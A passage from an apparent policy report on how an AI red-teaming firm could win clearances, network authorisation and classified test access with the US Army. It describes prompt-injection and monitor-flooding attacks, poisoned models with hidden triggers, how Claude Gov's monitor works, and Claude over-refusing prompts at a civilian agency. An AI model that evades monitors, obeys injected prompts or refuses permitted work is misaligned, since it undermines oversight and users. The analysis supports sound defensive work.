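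The second part of the Bridge Program deals with software accreditation. DIU aims to get software approved within weeks by using AI to help with the work and by starting the security process earlier, while a company is still developing its prototype.

The third part is testing, where DIU wants to run developmental and operational tests at the same time. This could save months, but soldiers may test a version that the developers are about to change, which would make the results out of date.

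According to DIU's *Bridge Program* page, these services are currently available only to companies in DIU's portfolio. The Army research award that otherwise suits the example firm best would therefore not make it eligible. A DIU prototype agreement would, which makes that route more attractive than it would be on price or speed alone.

DIU promised a new contract opportunity as the first step in its plan to hold clearances for startups. In September, Pearson said a company could describe its product or plans and, if selected, receive a low-cost prototype contract and clearance sponsorship. Vincent reports that DIU would probably hold the clearance for "north of one year". The firm could use that time to learn in classified meetings what the military needs.

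DIU appears to have kept the promise with CLASS ACT (Classified Access to Address Critical Technologies). DIU's *Work With Us* page describes it as a way to increase the number of companies with Top Secret clearance. CLASS ACT sought companies that could help counter unmanned systems at sea and required every key manager to be a US citizen. The page now lists no open opportunities under the Bridge Program, and DIU does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026.

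The example firm could not have applied because it doesn't work on maritime defence. Even if a later round covered AI testing, the firm would probably be ineligible while its foreign co-founder remained a key manager. The citizenship condition is stricter than the general rule, which lets DCSA clear a company if its board excludes a foreign executive from classified information. DIU may have wanted simple cases for a fast pilot, but the condition keeps out many of the startups that find the ordinary process hardest.

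A clearance that lasts only a little over a year may also expire during the 22-month wait for money in a new budget if the firm has no other classified work. MITRE recommends letting companies and people stay eligible for five years, which would cover that wait.

### How long clearances take

Published times mix estimates with completed cases:

| Approval | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Secret clearance for a company | 4 to 6 months | DARPA's estimate |
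| Clearance for a new site of a large, already cleared company | Just over 7 months on average, ranging from 1 to 17 | One company's calculation, reported by MITRE |
| Top Secret clearance for Anthropic | 18 months | Court order |
| FOCI review and remedy | Commonly 40 weeks or more | MITRE's interviews |
| Interim Secret clearance for a person | About 1 month | DARPA's estimate |
| Full Secret clearance for a person | About 3 months | DARPA's estimate |
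| Interim Top Secret clearance for a person under the Enhanced Security Program | About 180 days | MITRE |

The figure for Anthropic comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the 18-month vetting among the undisputed facts in the company's lawsuit over its exclusion from government work. The order doesn't explain why the vetting took so long, so the delay could have come from the higher level of clearance, the company's investors, DCSA's queue or something else. Still, the case shows that money and technical reputation don't guarantee a quick clearance. DCSA granted the clearance even though Anthropic's terms restricted some military uses of its model at the time.

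DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said in September 2026 that a "rapid FCL model" for startups backed by venture capital had cut the time needed to grant a facility clearance (FCL) five- to six-fold. He said DCSA now handles facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements in parallel and uses AI to sort and review cases.

If this applied to a case that used to take 18 months, DCSA would finish it in three to four. But Moore gave no starting figure or number of cases, and DCSA does not appear to have published either. Working in parallel can't explain the whole improvement. Doing three steps at once cuts the total time to a third at best, and only if the steps take equal time. The rest would have to come from automation, giving these startups priority, or choosing easier cases. If priority explains much of the improvement, other companies may be waiting longer.

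Having DCSA work on the steps in parallel will also help the example firm less than a company with no foreign ties, because the company's clearance can't arrive before the slowest step is finished. With a FOCI review of 40 weeks, getting the managers' personal clearances in one month instead of three wouldn't make the company's clearance arrive any sooner. The firm should plan for at least nine months and ask the Army for sponsorship as early in its research award as the programme office can justify a need for access.

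### What the citizenship rule does to AI safety teams

Many AI safety researchers at American companies and universities are not US citizens. A company can employ them and still get a facility clearance, because only its key managers and the staff who will see classified information need personal clearances. But non-citizens can do classified work only in rare cases. The government can grant a "limited access authorisation" to a foreign national with an unusual skill that a project urgently needs and no suitable citizen can supply. This authorisation goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country.

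Suppose three of the example firm's six attack researchers are foreign nationals, and one of them invented the firm's best method for extracting hidden data. That researcher can improve the method on a commercial model, but can't watch it run against the Army's version or read the classified results. If the attack fails, a cleared colleague may not be able to tell the researcher why. Red teaming depends on trying an attack, studying the model's refusal and changing the attack, so this separation can make the testing worse as well as slower.

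US law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents and certain other workers because of their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. A firm can reserve jobs that need a clearance for citizens, but it can't safely require citizenship for every job. Hiring only citizens would also mean losing good researchers, and most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship.

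The citizenship rule addresses a real risk. A foreign intelligence service would value a list of working attacks on a military model, and could put pressure on an employee with family in its country. Citizenship is an imprecise test of this risk, since citizens also have relatives abroad and some have spied for foreign governments. Background checks consider each person's circumstances more closely, but the rule excludes most foreign nationals before a check begins.

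The firm can reduce the damage by dividing the work. Foreign researchers would develop attacks on an unclassified copy of the base model, using invented data and tools similar to the Army's. Cleared engineers would then run those attacks on the Secret network and ask the Army to approve a short unclassified account of what worked. The firm should agree on this procedure with the Army before testing begins. Otherwise, the Army may release nothing, and half the research team would never learn whether its attacks succeeded.

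## Getting the product authorised to run on military networks

With clearances, the example firm's engineers could use the Army's Secret network, but they couldn't install their software on it. An authorising official must first sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the risk of running a given system for a given mission. The official judges the software together with the people who will use it and the procedures they will follow.

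A product normally needs a separate authorisation for each different mission. Vendors often miss this. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a common belief that approval by one programme, or a place on an approved software list, covers every later customer.

### The seven steps

The Pentagon has long made these decisions through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a procedure that NIST wrote for all federal systems. The firm and its Army programme office would share the work:

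| Step | What they do | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Find an authorising official and learn what evidence that official wants | No central directory lists the officials |
| Categorise | Grade the harm from a leak, a corrupted file or an outage | Two offices grade the same data differently |
| Select | Choose the controls (security requirements) that apply | Officials rarely publish the ones they care about |
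| Implement | Put the controls in place and upload evidence | The evidence goes out of date in the queue |
| Assess | Let an assessor compare the evidence with the real system | The assessor doesn't know the technology |
| Authorise | Ask the official to accept the remaining risk | The official returns the package for missing documents |
| Monitor | Report changes and new weaknesses | Nobody has defined which changes matter |

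NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred usually apply to a military system. Some authorising officials want all the applicable controls in place before they sign the authorisation, while others accept a small set of critical ones. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, who use different forms and procedures.

The example firm would list every component in its software and the accounts and network connections the software needs. It would also supply security scan results and instructions for updating the software. The full package also contains a security plan and a list of known weaknesses, with a date for fixing each one.

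The assessor reads the package, interviews staff and checks that the system matches its description. Good assessors also ask what an attacker could do with the system, while weaker ones only confirm that each document exists, which Carroll calls "compliance theater". Some assessors have asked for physical hardware records for cloud systems, so a tool that attacks language models may well confuse them.

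The official can authorise the system for up to three years, authorise it with conditions, or refuse. An outside contractor can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. If the programme has money for just one year, the official may authorise the system only for that year, because there may be nobody to fix flaws found later. The example firm's short research award could therefore shorten its authorisation. If the Army's model also handled the most sensitive intelligence, the programme would need a second authorisation from an official in the intelligence agencies.

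### How long it takes

Carroll searched public and internal government records for how long authorisation typically takes and found no figures for the whole process or any single stage. The best available figure comes from a cybersecurity company's internal survey of 20 projects, in which authorisation took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for logins to the portals where officials keep their requirements. Twenty projects from one company can't establish a typical time, but they show that the process can take three years.

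Claims of an authorisation to operate (ATO) "in a day" mostly describe programmes that already had an authorisation, automated evidence and a working relationship with the authorising official. Practitioners told Carroll that a newcomer loses much of its time before it implements any security controls. One DIU programme found officials with a backlog of more than a year.

Carroll doesn't give a typical cost either. If two of the example firm's engineers worked on nothing else for 18 months, their pay would come to $600,000, before any fees for hosting or outside advice. Over 36 months it would come to $1.2 million, equal to almost a quarter of one year's payroll for the firm.

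Authorising officials have little reason to hurry, because they answer for a breach but nobody has traditionally held them responsible for a delay. Section 1521 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 begins to change this by requiring deadlines, an appeal procedure, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), one of whom was the Marine Corps' authorising official, argue that the slow pace is rarely one party's fault and that vendors and programme managers often arrive unprepared. DIU's Bridge Program helps its own portfolio companies with the authorisation paperwork.

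### The replacement announced in 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct as the successor to the RMF. In the announcement, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025), the department called the RMF "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes".

The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, an official chart, matches them to the old steps. Design covers preparing, categorising the system and selecting controls, and each of the other phases corresponds to one remaining step. Authorisation is one of those steps, so an official still has to authorise the system.

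The larger change is in ten principles meant to guide the work, including automation, continuous monitoring, a focus on critical controls and the reuse of other bodies' assessments. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of three-year approvals. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* also lists better training for "RMF practitioners" among the principles, so the Pentagon evidently expected the same staff to carry on.

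There has been little visible progress since then. In March 2026 the Pentagon's new chief information officer, Davies, told a Senate subcommittee that a review of risk management was under way and that the authorisation process would change, but did not mention the construct (Davies, 2026, *Transforming the Department of War’s Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program*). Davies has since approved narrower guidance on what the Pentagon calls "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

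In August, Carroll judged the construct too new to evaluate. It seemed most likely to help cloud applications that fit easily into existing government platforms, and less likely to help commercial products not designed to government standards, which are what most startups sell.

The construct doesn't replace CMMC, but Akin's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) says contractors may have to provide live monitoring data. The example firm should therefore prepare for the seven old steps but generate its evidence automatically, so it can update the package whenever its software changes.

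### FedRAMP and the impact levels

A firm that offers its product as a cloud service faces additional checks. FedRAMP assesses a commercial cloud service once so that many federal agencies can reuse the results. The Pentagon builds its own impact levels on top. Under the AI cybersecurity tailoring guide that DoD (2025) published in July 2025, a FedRAMP authorisation is enough for level 2, and higher levels need more:

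| Impact level | What it permits | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information | A FedRAMP authorisation |
| 4 | CUI | FedRAMP plus extra Pentagon controls |
| 5 | CUI in national security systems | A stricter and more expensive set of controls |
| 6 | Secret information | A classified environment, which FedRAMP doesn't cover |

The Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 years ago. The levels apply only to cloud services, so the example firm doesn't need one for software it installs on the Army's own servers.

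A provider needs a Pentagon body to sponsor it before it can reach level 4 or above. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's shared networks, then issues a provisional authorisation. Each customer's authorising official can rely on the provisional authorisation but must still sign one for the customer's own use.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is vague. It depends on whether a system is critical to a military or intelligence mission, and commanders tend to consider their own systems critical. Many programmes choose level 5 even for development systems, because moving up halfway through is more disruptive than starting at level 5. A startup can end up paying for protection its data may not need.

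Sponsorship is a bottleneck for FedRAMP as well. Agencies told GAO that they wanted new cloud services but didn't want the cost of sponsoring them. Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* describes a proposed temporary exception. Providers that had already made substantial progress could apply without a sponsor if they submitted a complete package by 16 December 2026. A firm starting in December could not meet that deadline.

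FedRAMP is also replacing its authorisation scheme. According to its *What's Changing in 2026*, it is renaming authorisations "certifications" because too many people took an authorisation to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. Classes A to D replace Low, Moderate and High. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Rev 5*, the planned Class C matches Moderate, the grade that contractors' cloud services need for CUI, and Class D matches High. Class A is a new level for pilots. The programme retired its "FedRAMP Ready" label in July (FedRAMP, 2026) and wants providers to move up through the classes as agencies show interest.

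Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that the new rules let providers choose and justify many of their own security methods. Providers must also use automation to keep their evidence current, according to FedScoop. This should suit a software startup better than filling in a long set of Word templates. However, two providers may now meet the same goal in quite different ways, so an agency will need more expertise to compare them.

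FedRAMP will enforce the rules from 1 January 2027 and stop accepting applications under the old scheme, Rev5, on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications last until at least the end of 2028. A startup should begin with the new scheme, FedRAMP 20x, because if it got a Rev5 certification in June 2027, it could count on only about 18 months' use before having to move to 20x.

### Three ways onto a network

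The example firm could seek its own authorisation, run its product inside another company's authorised environment, or install it on a system that the Army has already authorised.

| Route | What the firm still has to prove | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Its own authorisation | Every applicable control, from locked server rooms to activity logs | It takes the most time and money |
| Another company's environment | The controls specific to its own application | The host charges fees and must hold the right level |
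| The customer's system | That the software adds no unacceptable risk there | The approval covers one customer |

Vannevar, which sells AI software for national security work, took the second route. ExecutiveBiz's *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Enabled Mission Systems* repeats the company's statement that it got FedRAMP High authorisation "within months" by working with Knox Systems. The article gives no start date or price. FedRAMP High doesn't authorise a product to run on the Pentagon's Secret networks, so the same arrangement wouldn't solve the example firm's problem.

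Other hosts do serve military programmes, including Second Front's Game Warden and the Air Force's Platform One. Carroll estimates that such platforms can cover more than 80% of an application's controls. If 400 controls applied, the example firm would have to prove fewer than 80 itself. These would include some of the hardest, such as controls on who may launch an attack, what the software may attack and where the results go.

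Installing on the Army's system suits the firm best, because the Army already has a network, an official who answers for it and a programme office that wants the software. Under the Pentagon's Assess Only procedure, an assessor examines a component without authorising it separately, and the programme office adds the results to the host system's package. The firm would have to show that its software can't give an intruder a way in, slow the network or send data where it shouldn't go. It would avoid most of the cost of the other routes, but a second customer would have to make its own decision.

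### Why officials repeat one another's reviews

Reciprocity means that one official accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. Pentagon policy encourages it, and the defence act for fiscal 2025 required the department to make officials accept security analysis that another part of the military had already approved. Carroll nevertheless finds that programme offices often give up on reciprocity and start the assessment again.

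Authorising officials ask for different controls and formats, so an authorisation package prepared for the Air Force may not meet the Army's requirements. Officials also can't search one another's repositories, and the original official must approve each request to see a package. An official who accepts someone else's work gains little and takes some of the blame if it turns out to be wrong. An official can escalate a dispute to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but a programme in a hurry may find it quicker to write a new package.

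Some of this repetition is justified. Suppose the Army approves the red-teaming software for an isolated test server, and the Navy wants to run it on a live network that carries data on ship movements. The list of components and the code scans should still be valid. The Army's review of accounts, connections and the effects of a crash won't be, because all three are different on the Navy's network. A sensible Navy official would accept the evidence about the product and examine only the new environment.

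Carroll would go further and give any system in certain approved classes the right to run across the services after a single authorisation, with exclusions for cases such as nuclear command. That seems reasonable for a document editor, but a tool that attacks other software is a poor candidate because most of its risk comes from which systems it is used against.

### What AI adds to the review

Under DoD's tailoring guide, an AI model doesn't need an authorisation, but the computers and software that host it do. The model goes through Assess Only, and its origin, training background, scan results and security tests join the host's package. The guide adds several subjects to an ordinary review:

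| Subject | Threat | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker adds or relabels examples so that a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | Records of where the data came from, and control over who can change it |
| Model files | Someone steals, alters or replaces the model | Integrity checks, a secure store and a list of software components |
| Inputs | An enemy crafts inputs that fool the model, or queries that reveal its training data or let them copy it | Access limits, input checks and output filters |
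| Monitoring | Performance drifts, or an enemy floods the system with junk | Alerts for unusual behaviour, and scans with every new model |

The example firm's software also contains a model, because it uses an AI judge to score answers. If the judge is an open-weight model, its developer may never have published the training data. The firm can prove that its copy matches the file the developer released, but a model poisoned before release would pass that check and still contain the trigger. The official then has to accept a gap in the evidence or refuse the model.

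The guide lists controls for each organisation to select from and says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is sufficient. It leaves performance standards to other guidance. Authorising officials aren't responsible for how well a model performs, but its results should inform their decision.

If scans find a serious flaw, the team must fix it and retest the model, in case the fix has changed its behaviour. An official who wants to proceed without fixing the flaw must record the reasons and the remaining risk.

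### Products that attack and products that watch

These safeguards can interfere with a red-teaming tool. Most hostile prompts are plain text and won't trigger a virus scanner, but a serious test may also include booby-trapped documents, malicious code or tampered model files, which the network's defences are designed to delete. If the tool sends thousands of prompts, the Army's security staff may also mistake them for a real attack.

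DoD's guide requires a written agreement when an AI system exchanges data with systems outside its own boundary, partly so that defenders don't mistake its activity for an intruder's. Its suggested controls include restricting a system's ability to attack other systems. The example firm can't promise that its software never attacks anything, but it can limit the targets to named test copies of the model and have the network block its access to everything else.

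The firm could also ask the Army to exempt its attack files from scanning. It should limit the exemption to one folder on one server, since an intruder could hide malware in a larger unscanned area. Staff could check each file's digital fingerprint against an approved list before use, which would reveal anything added later. Encrypting the files would be an easier way to get them past the scanner, but it would also prevent the Army from inspecting them.

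Monitoring products have the opposite problem, because they look harmless but need extensive access. A monitor that reads every prompt and answer collects the system's most sensitive material in one place. If it can also block answers or shut down an agent, a fault in the monitor can stop the mission. Carroll describes a similar dispute over the military's own security centres, which ask for administrator access to applications they don't fully understand and could cause the outages they are supposed to prevent.

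A vendor can reduce the risk by giving the monitor a read-only copy of the traffic and having a separate component do the blocking. The monitor may then raise the alarm only after a harmful answer has reached the user. The vendor and the Army also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. The Army might prefer to keep using a tool that summarises maintenance records while the monitor is down, but it would usually be safer to stop an agent that can reassign units.

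Enemies can also attack the monitor. The guide warns that they may send junk queries to raise the cost of monitoring. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 exchanges a day and wrongly flags 1%. If an Army analyst needs five minutes to review each of the 1,000 false alarms, the reviews take more than 80 hours of work a day. An enemy who could double the number of alarms could hide a real attack among them without defeating the software. An assessor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate along with the list of permissions.

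### When the model changes every month

A three-year authorisation for a model that changes monthly would cover 36 versions, of which the assessor would have examined only the first. If the Army fully reviewed the versions one at a time, at six weeks each, it would finish about eight of the 12 released each year. The Pentagon's target of getting new models to users within 30 days of release makes full reviews even harder.

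Under DoD's guide, adding a model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorisation, but the team must scan the model and add its evidence to the authorisation package. The authorising official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require a new decision. Teams must also decide in advance what would make them retrain a model.

The Pentagon can also grant a continuous authorisation, under which an official approves the process for building and testing updates instead of each update. The programme must monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively and build security checks into development. This helps an established product but doesn't make the first authorisation easier. As of July 2025, the Pentagon had not yet defined the specific requirements for AI systems to qualify.

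Automated scans also miss much of what changes in a new model. They can find a vulnerable software library, but a model's weights are just numbers, so only new tests of the model's behaviour can show that it leaks data more readily than the previous version.

Carroll recommends continuous red teaming by AI agents once a system meets its critical controls, instead of completing the rest of the checklist. Programmes would set aside part of their budgets to pay for it. The proposal covers attacks on whole systems, not just language models, but it would create a market for firms like the one in the example. It would also produce an up-to-date record of the military's weaknesses, which Carroll recognises as a serious risk.

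For now, the biggest practical problem is that programmes must report "significant" changes without a precise definition of the word. The example firm should propose its own definitions before the official signs:

| Change | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| New hostile prompts in plain text | Record them and carry on |
| New malicious files or code | Get the security team's approval before loading them |
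| New version of the AI judge | Scan it and compare its scores with human verdicts on a fixed set of transcripts |
| New version of the Army's model | Scan it, repeat the red-teaming tests and let the official judge the risk |
| New network connection or wider permissions | Ask for a new authorisation decision |

Without such an agreement, the firm and the programme office would have to decide at every release whether to leave soldiers with an outdated version or install an update that the official might later reject.

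## Testing AI on classified networks

Once the authorising official has approved its software, the example firm can test the model the Army uses on its Secret network. Two cleared engineers travel to an Army site to send the model 3,000 hostile prompts. In an ordinary job, the software would send progress data to the firm's office, where colleagues could fix bugs and try new attacks the same day. On the Secret network, the software can't connect to the office, and the engineers can't take their results home until the Army has reviewed them.

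### One test from start to finish

The firm first has to get its software onto the classified network. Army staff scan the firm's disc, compare each file with the approved list and copy the files across. If someone connects a writable drive to a Secret computer, the drive usually counts as Secret from then on and stays at the site. If the engineers forget a software library, they need another transfer, so they should bring everything they might need, including manuals and the AI judge. The site can't simply set up a faster connection, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* lets a national manager direct how agencies keep classification levels apart.

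The Army then gives the engineers access to a test copy of the model, but not to its weights. The copy should match the one officers use, including its databases and permissions. Army staff choose which Secret documents the test copy can read. The engineers need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see each document, so the collection may be narrower than the one officers use. If the test found no problems, that would be weak evidence about how the model handles the documents the Army left out.

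Commercial software often sends its maker automatic reports of crashes and use, called telemetry. At the Army site, the engineers have to diagnose a crash without telemetry or a web search. They can't send the crash log to a colleague either, since it may contain text from a Secret document. The firm can prepare by designing logs that record only error codes and by rehearsing the whole test on an unclassified machine with no internet connection. MYSTIC DEPOT bidders face the same problem.

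If attack software uses an online model to write new prompts, the engineers need to replace that model with one that runs on the Army's hardware. A smaller model may write weaker attacks, so the engineers should first compare the two on an unclassified target. Otherwise, they could take the failure of weaker attacks as evidence that the model being tested is safer.

People with clearances then have to check the scores. Any good tester can see whether the model obeyed a hostile prompt, but only someone who knows the operation can tell whether a harmless-looking answer gives away the operation's date. If an officer needs four minutes for each transcript, reading all 3,000 would take 200 hours. Suppose the AI judge flags 300 transcripts as failures, and the officer reads those and a random 300 of the remaining 2,700, which takes 40 hours. If the officer finds no failures in the random sample,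 the firm can be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than 25 failures among the 2,700. The Army might reasonably decide that 25 is too many for a model that reads war plans, and pay for more reading.

Finally, the engineers write two reports at the Army site or a shared classified site. The full report lists every successful prompt and stays on the classified side. The short report contains what they hope to take home, and an official must review it before it leaves.

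### Who decides whether a finding is classified

Only an original classification authority, an official with delegated power to decide what needs protection and at what level, can classify a new kind of finding. The Pentagon has hundreds of them. *EO 13526* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires them to take annual training that covers how to avoid over-classification.

The engineers usually apply classification decisions that an authority has already recorded in the programme's security classification guide. The guide might classify every working attack on the Army's model as Secret but leave the number of attempts unclassified. If the engineers find something that seems to need classification but isn't covered by the guide, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A guide written for ordinary software may not mention prompts, transcripts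 or AI judges, so the firm should ask for entries on them before the test begins.

The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone else produces for it, so the firm's existing attack library stays unclassified.

Findings can also become classified in combination. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), applies when unclassified items together reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. Suppose one finding names the model behind a planning assistant, a second describes a prompt format that makes the model ignore its instructions, and a third identifies the database the assistant reads. An enemy with all three would know how to attack a particular headquarters.

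A report with 40 findings contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. No reviewer can check them all, so the easiest safe choice is to classify the whole report. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, because the Navy's networks hold so much data, the Navy has told officials to consider classification by compilation when they update their classification guides.

A guide to classification on the Federation of American Scientists' website argues that classifying a collection of unclassified items achieves little if an adversary can collect the same items. This argument is strong for attacks that anyone can find online, but much weaker for the results of a test on an Army network, which an adversary can't collect independently.

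The Pentagon is about to try automating some of this work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a 5 October memorandum from the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, orders a small deployment of ACME, an Air Force system, within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The reported terms don't mention AI test results, but ACME would presumably cover them.

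ACME could give the example firm faster and more consistent answers, and software can check far more combinations of findings than a person. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but could also spread mistakes faster. An adversary might piece together secrets from many small releases.

Red-team reports would be difficult for such a system to handle because they contain a lot of text that makes language models misbehave. If ACME uses a language model to read them, a hostile prompt quoted as evidence could influence the classification. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the pilot would use.

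### Improving the product and warning the developer

Suppose 42 prompts break the Army's model, and 12 of them exploit a weakness in the commercial model it is based on. Hospitals and banks may use the same commercial model, and its developer would want to fix the weakness. If the Army classifies the finding, the testing firm can't tell the developer's uncleared staff. The Army could brief the developer's cleared staff, but they would have to persuade their uncleared colleagues to retrain the commercial model without explaining why.

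The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse might help with bugs in the software that runs a model, but it is less suited to a model's tendency to leak documents, which developers usually have to train out or filter rather than patch.

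The firm also has a problem with its product, because its engineers can't forget the 12 prompts. If the next release suddenly concentrates on similar attacks, the change could reveal what worked.

The firm can avoid part of the problem by running its whole attack library on the commercial model before the Army contract begins and keeping a dated record. Any attack that works there is the firm's own unclassified result, which it can report to the developer and use to improve the product. It still can't reveal which of those attacks also worked at the Army site. If its engineers invent an attack during the classified test, the Army must release a description before the firm can report or use it.

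### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

A visiting red team may know more than a model's developer about how the model performs on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave an unusually detailed public account in its 27 August 2026 order in Anthropic's lawsuit. Most of the technical facts come from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not rebut them and relied on some itself.

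The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a much weaker second layer. Its monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

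The usage policy for Claude Gov is only a contractual limit. Anthropic can't enforce it technically and can't see the department's prompts, so it would have to learn of a breach from someone else.

The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic only responds to the department's feedback and requests, and doesn't run or supervise the tests.

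This arrangement leaves monitoring after deployment to the department. A high risk score doesn't stop anything by itself, so the scores help only if somebody there reads them and can act on them. An assurance firm could supply those reviewers or a separate tool that blocks dangerous actions.

The arrangement also has a security benefit. Officials had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the court found unrebutted evidence that it couldn't. Deployed models don't change on their own, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut them down, so it can't repair them either. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and in the meantime the department can only restrict the old model's use or add protection around it. An unchanged model can also perform worse as officers give it new kinds of tasks and documents.

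Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is weak evidence of reliability when the company can't see the prompts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude, found that it was refusing some prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Users notice a refusal immediately, but they may never notice a confident mistake in an intelligence summary, and on a classified network the developer has no independent way to find it.

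The department could give developers monthly counts of high-risk prompts, sorted by type. Even these counts could be sensitive, since a sudden rise might reveal that officers were planning an operation. Releasing them several months late would reduce that risk, and they would still be useful to developers training the next model.

### Substitutes for classified data

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping classified data away from the vendor:

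| Substitute | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | The firm invents documents that resemble the Army's | It may leave out the patterns that cause real failures |
| Unclassified proxy | The firm tests a similar task with public material | Success may not carry over to the military task |
| Government-run test | Officials run the firm's tool and return approved scores | The firm can't examine the failures |
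| Double-blind test | Secure hardware hides the model from the tester and the prompts from the model's owner | It needs approved hardware, and officials must still approve the results |

Synthetic data suits early development because the firm can inspect every failure and share it with foreign researchers. But the firm can only include difficulties it has thought of. Real logistics records contain old abbreviations, contradictions and missing entries, and any of these might cause a model to make errors.

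DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, is an example of an unclassified proxy. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), its 600 questions cover realistic chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale does not share them with model developers. The roughly 30 models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

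These results show how much chemistry the models know and how poorly their refusals match the danger, but not whether a model could help someone make a particular weapon. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Officials can draw on classified knowledge that Scale's question writers may not have.

Government-run tests have a longer record. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, ran a programme from 2019 to find trojans (hidden triggers) in AI models. Outside teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a technique that worked for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, such as language processing, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods.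 Techniques that looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights were also much less effective on large, complex models.

This is the closest evidence on transfer, and it suggests the Army shouldn't assume a tool will work on a new kind of system. But moving from images to language is a bigger change than moving from unclassified to Secret versions of the same logistics task, so the losses may be smaller in the second case. No published study appears to compare a model's results on classified data with its results on an unclassified substitute.

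The Army could measure this itself by running the same 300 prompts against the proxy and the real system. It could then release only two figures: the share of the proxy's failures that also occurred on the real system, and the share of the real system's failures that the proxy missed. If the second figure were high, the firm would know that its proxy made the real system look safer than it was, without learning any of the prompts.

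In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) offer a more technical solution. They run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the cloud provider can't read it. The model's owner and the tester each get a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and check it against published code. If it matches, they upload the model and the prompts. After both approve the code, the test runs, and the tester receives only aggregate scores. Either party can hide parts of its own code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

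In the first live test, the team ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Many of the team members work for Google, which supplied both the model and the cloud, but the test involved outside organisations that had their own prompts to protect. The method still requires users to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against them.

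The pilot used a commercial cloud, so it doesn't prove that the method would work on a classified network. A Secret prompt remains classified when encrypted, so the Army would need an enclave in a cloud approved for Secret data. It would also have to decide whether even the total score was safe to release. The developer would learn from aggregate scores that its model had failed, but not how to fix it.

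### What government evaluators do in classified settings

The US government's main civilian AI tester is a centre within NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the latest name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

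According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments".

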